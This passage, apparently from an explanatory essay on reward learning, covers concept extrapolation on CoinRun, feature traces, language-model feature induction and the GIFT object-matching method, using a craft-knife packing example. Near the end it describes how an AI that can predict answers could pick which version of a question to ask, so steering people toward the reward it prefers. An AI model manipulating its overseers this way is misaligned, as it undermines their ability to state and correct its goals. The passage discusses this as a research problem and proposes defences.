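Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the procedure on *CoinRun*, the game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. They first trained their agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded what it saw, without receiving any reward. ACE used these recordings to produce two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

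In one version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate reward and picked the right candidate. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of that reward. In the other, which the researchers call "prudent", nobody chose, and the agent maximised the plain average of the two candidates rather than the sum of their logarithms. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

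| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline that always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because the agent beat the baseline by 16.2 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by only 3.6. More plainly, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, compared with 41% for the standard agent. This is a real gain from a single bit of human feedback, but it is well short of the "solving" in the paper's subtitle. Some of the gain could come from the extra practice in the new levels, although the agent did turn back for coins that the standard agent ignored.

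The game also suits the prudent agent because the agent can usually collect the coin and then carry on to the end. An average would be much less useful if the agent had to choose between the two goals.

The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how it generated the two rewards, so other researchers could not have repeated the experiment from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues published a description two years later, marked "patent pending", but it covers image and text classifiers, not reinforcement learning.

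### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

Another approach is to get better features from people. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) argues that demonstrations of a whole task are a poor way to teach features, because too many explanations fit the same demonstration. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop might want to protect the laptop, or might like curved paths.

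A person can teach the robot a missing feature separately with a "feature trace". To teach closeness to the laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm directly above it and moves the arm steadily away. The person gives no numbers, but each position should have a lower feature value than the one before. A trace of 50 positions gives a neural network 1,225 ordered pairs to learn from. When the robot detects that its list of features is incomplete, it can ask for traces of the missing one.

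In most tests, rewards built on these features generalised better than rewards learned directly from raw positions. The results were less clear when novices had taught the features in a simulator.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, replaced the human teacher with a language model. Their robot learns a reward from its current features, plans a trajectory and compares it with the person's demonstration. If the two differ, the language model names one missing feature that would explain the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot then adds the feature and repeats the process until its trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

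In a test on a simulated arm that had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop, the method scored 0.90 when the destination changed, on a scale from the worst trajectory (0) to the best (1). The score was 0.53 when the language model proposed all the features at once without seeing a demonstration, and 0.40 when the robot learned from raw positions, hardly better than choosing at random (0.37). The advantage disappeared when the person wanted the cup kept away from people. The method scored 0.66 on that task, compared with 0.67 when the language model wrote the whole reward.

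Peng and colleagues used the true features to decide when to stop the loop, which a real robot could not do. They also note that the method works only where the language model's predictions match what the person wants. A feature such as "distance to the laptop" is still undefined in a home with a phone and no laptop.

### From paintbrushes to modelling clay

GIFT, which Amin and colleagues published in March 2026, is designed for new objects. It keeps the learned reward fixed and translates each new situation into one the reward already covers:

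1. The robot learns a reward from a person's demonstrations, such as packing a paintbrush in a backpack.
2. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as shortest paths, and writes down the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies".
3. In a new scene, the language model judges whether each object is relevant to that intent. It matches a relevant object to the training object with the same role, and labels any other object a distractor.
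4. The robot scores possible trajectories with the old reward, as if the matched objects were the training objects.

The reward of a new trajectory ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)), where f makes the substitutions and leaves positions unchanged. If packing a paintbrush earns a reward of +1, so does packing modelling clay, because both are art supplies. Packing a toothbrush earns no reward because it counts as a distractor.

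Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects: image similarity, similarity between written descriptions, and the same language model without the intent. They tested the methods on four simulated tasks (placing a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer) with more than 50 objects that did not appear in training. They measured how often each method gave the better of two trajectories the higher reward.

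GIFT did best in every task, beating the next best method by about 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by about 7% in the two simpler ones. The image and text methods made predictable mistakes. They put a toothbrush and a broomstick close to a paintbrush, and modelling clay far from it. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to tune how similar two objects had to be for a match, reducing one kind of error in these methods increased another.

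On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone among the valuables. In this small test, each method scored a few candidate trajectories with unfamiliar objects. In the simulations, the researchers chose the intents, and a known reward determined which trajectory was better, so the results don't show how well GIFT infers what ordinary users want.

### When a matched object differs in a way that matters

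Suppose a parent shows the robot how to pack a ten-year-old's bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush and a sketchbook. The next class requires a craft knife. A craft knife is also an art supply, so GIFT could match it to the paintbrush and give the robot +1 for packing it, even though the blade could injure the child.

The demonstrations could not have prevented this because they contained no sharp objects, just as the training maps in Lavaland contained no lava. The matching makes the problem harder to notice because the reward function receives only the word "paintbrush".

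Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the errors that matching can cause, but they assume that the reward changes by at most a constant L times the dissimilarity between two situations, as judged in light of the intent. In their implementation, dissimilarity is 0 for matched objects and 1 otherwise, so matched objects must deserve exactly the same reward. If the language model overlooks sharpness, this assumption is false and the limit no longer applies.

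Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT cannot yet abstain when it is unsure, and that the language model sometimes writes an intent that is too broad or too narrow. They used GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models would probably miss fewer properties. But even a better model would have to guess how much this parent minds blades.

A natural addition would be to generate several candidate intents, as Armstrong's procedure does with rewards. "Pack art supplies" and "pack art supplies that are safe for a child" both fit the demonstrations, and both include clay, but only the first includes the knife. The robot could then identify the knife as something to ask about, provided that the second intent is among its candidates.

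### When the designer has no settled preference

Asking assumes that the parent has an answer. The parent may say yes if the robot asks, "Shall I pack everything the teacher listed?", but no if it asks, "Shall I put a blade in the school bag?" Perhaps neither answer reveals an existing preference, because the parent had never thought about the question.

Concept extrapolation, inverse reward design and methods that choose which questions to ask are all easiest to justify if there is a true reward to recover. The main objection to concept extrapolation, which also applies to the other two, is that there may not be one. If the parent has no preference about the knife until somebody asks, the robot's choice of question helps to create the answer.

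*Reward splintering for AI design* discusses this danger. An AI that can predict the answer to each version of a question can choose its own reward function by choosing which version to ask. The paper proposes giving the AI examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, and having it prefer the honest kind. This eventually stops working, because a capable enough AI could get either answer using only questions that count as honest, and it could already predict any further labels, so they would teach it nothing. It would then have to extrapolate using its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

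The robot can often defer to a person. It can leave the knife on the table, pack everything else and tell the parent. This does little harm when the decision can wait, but a car that is already on a wet road can't wait for an answer. Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for systems that are less intelligent than we are.

If the decision can't wait, the robot can cautiously choose something acceptable under every plausible answer. Armstrong points out that most people have no defined value for the Mona Lisa in human lives, but few of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or without people. Caution therefore works well when people are unsure of the exact terms of a trade-off. It helps less with the knife, which is either in the bag or not.

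The third reply is to let people form a view. The parent could hear both versions of the question, ask the teacher about supervision and then decide. Societies do the same on a larger scale. Franklin and colleagues note that much of a parliament's legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the phrase did not intend women to vote, but many people now see this as a faithful extension of it.

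This seems the best reply when there is time for it, but it changes what success means. Regret has no fixed value here, because part of the true reward doesn't exist until people have decided. Experiments can't test this process if a program with a fixed reward answers the questions.

The objection probably affects only a minority of new combinations. Hardly anyone needs to reflect before deciding that a car should slow down on a wet road. The objection matters most when two things people value conflict for the first time. A robot can check for such cases by asking about the same case in two different ways. If the answers agree, it can treat the preference as settled; otherwise, it should show the parent both answers before it packs the bag.
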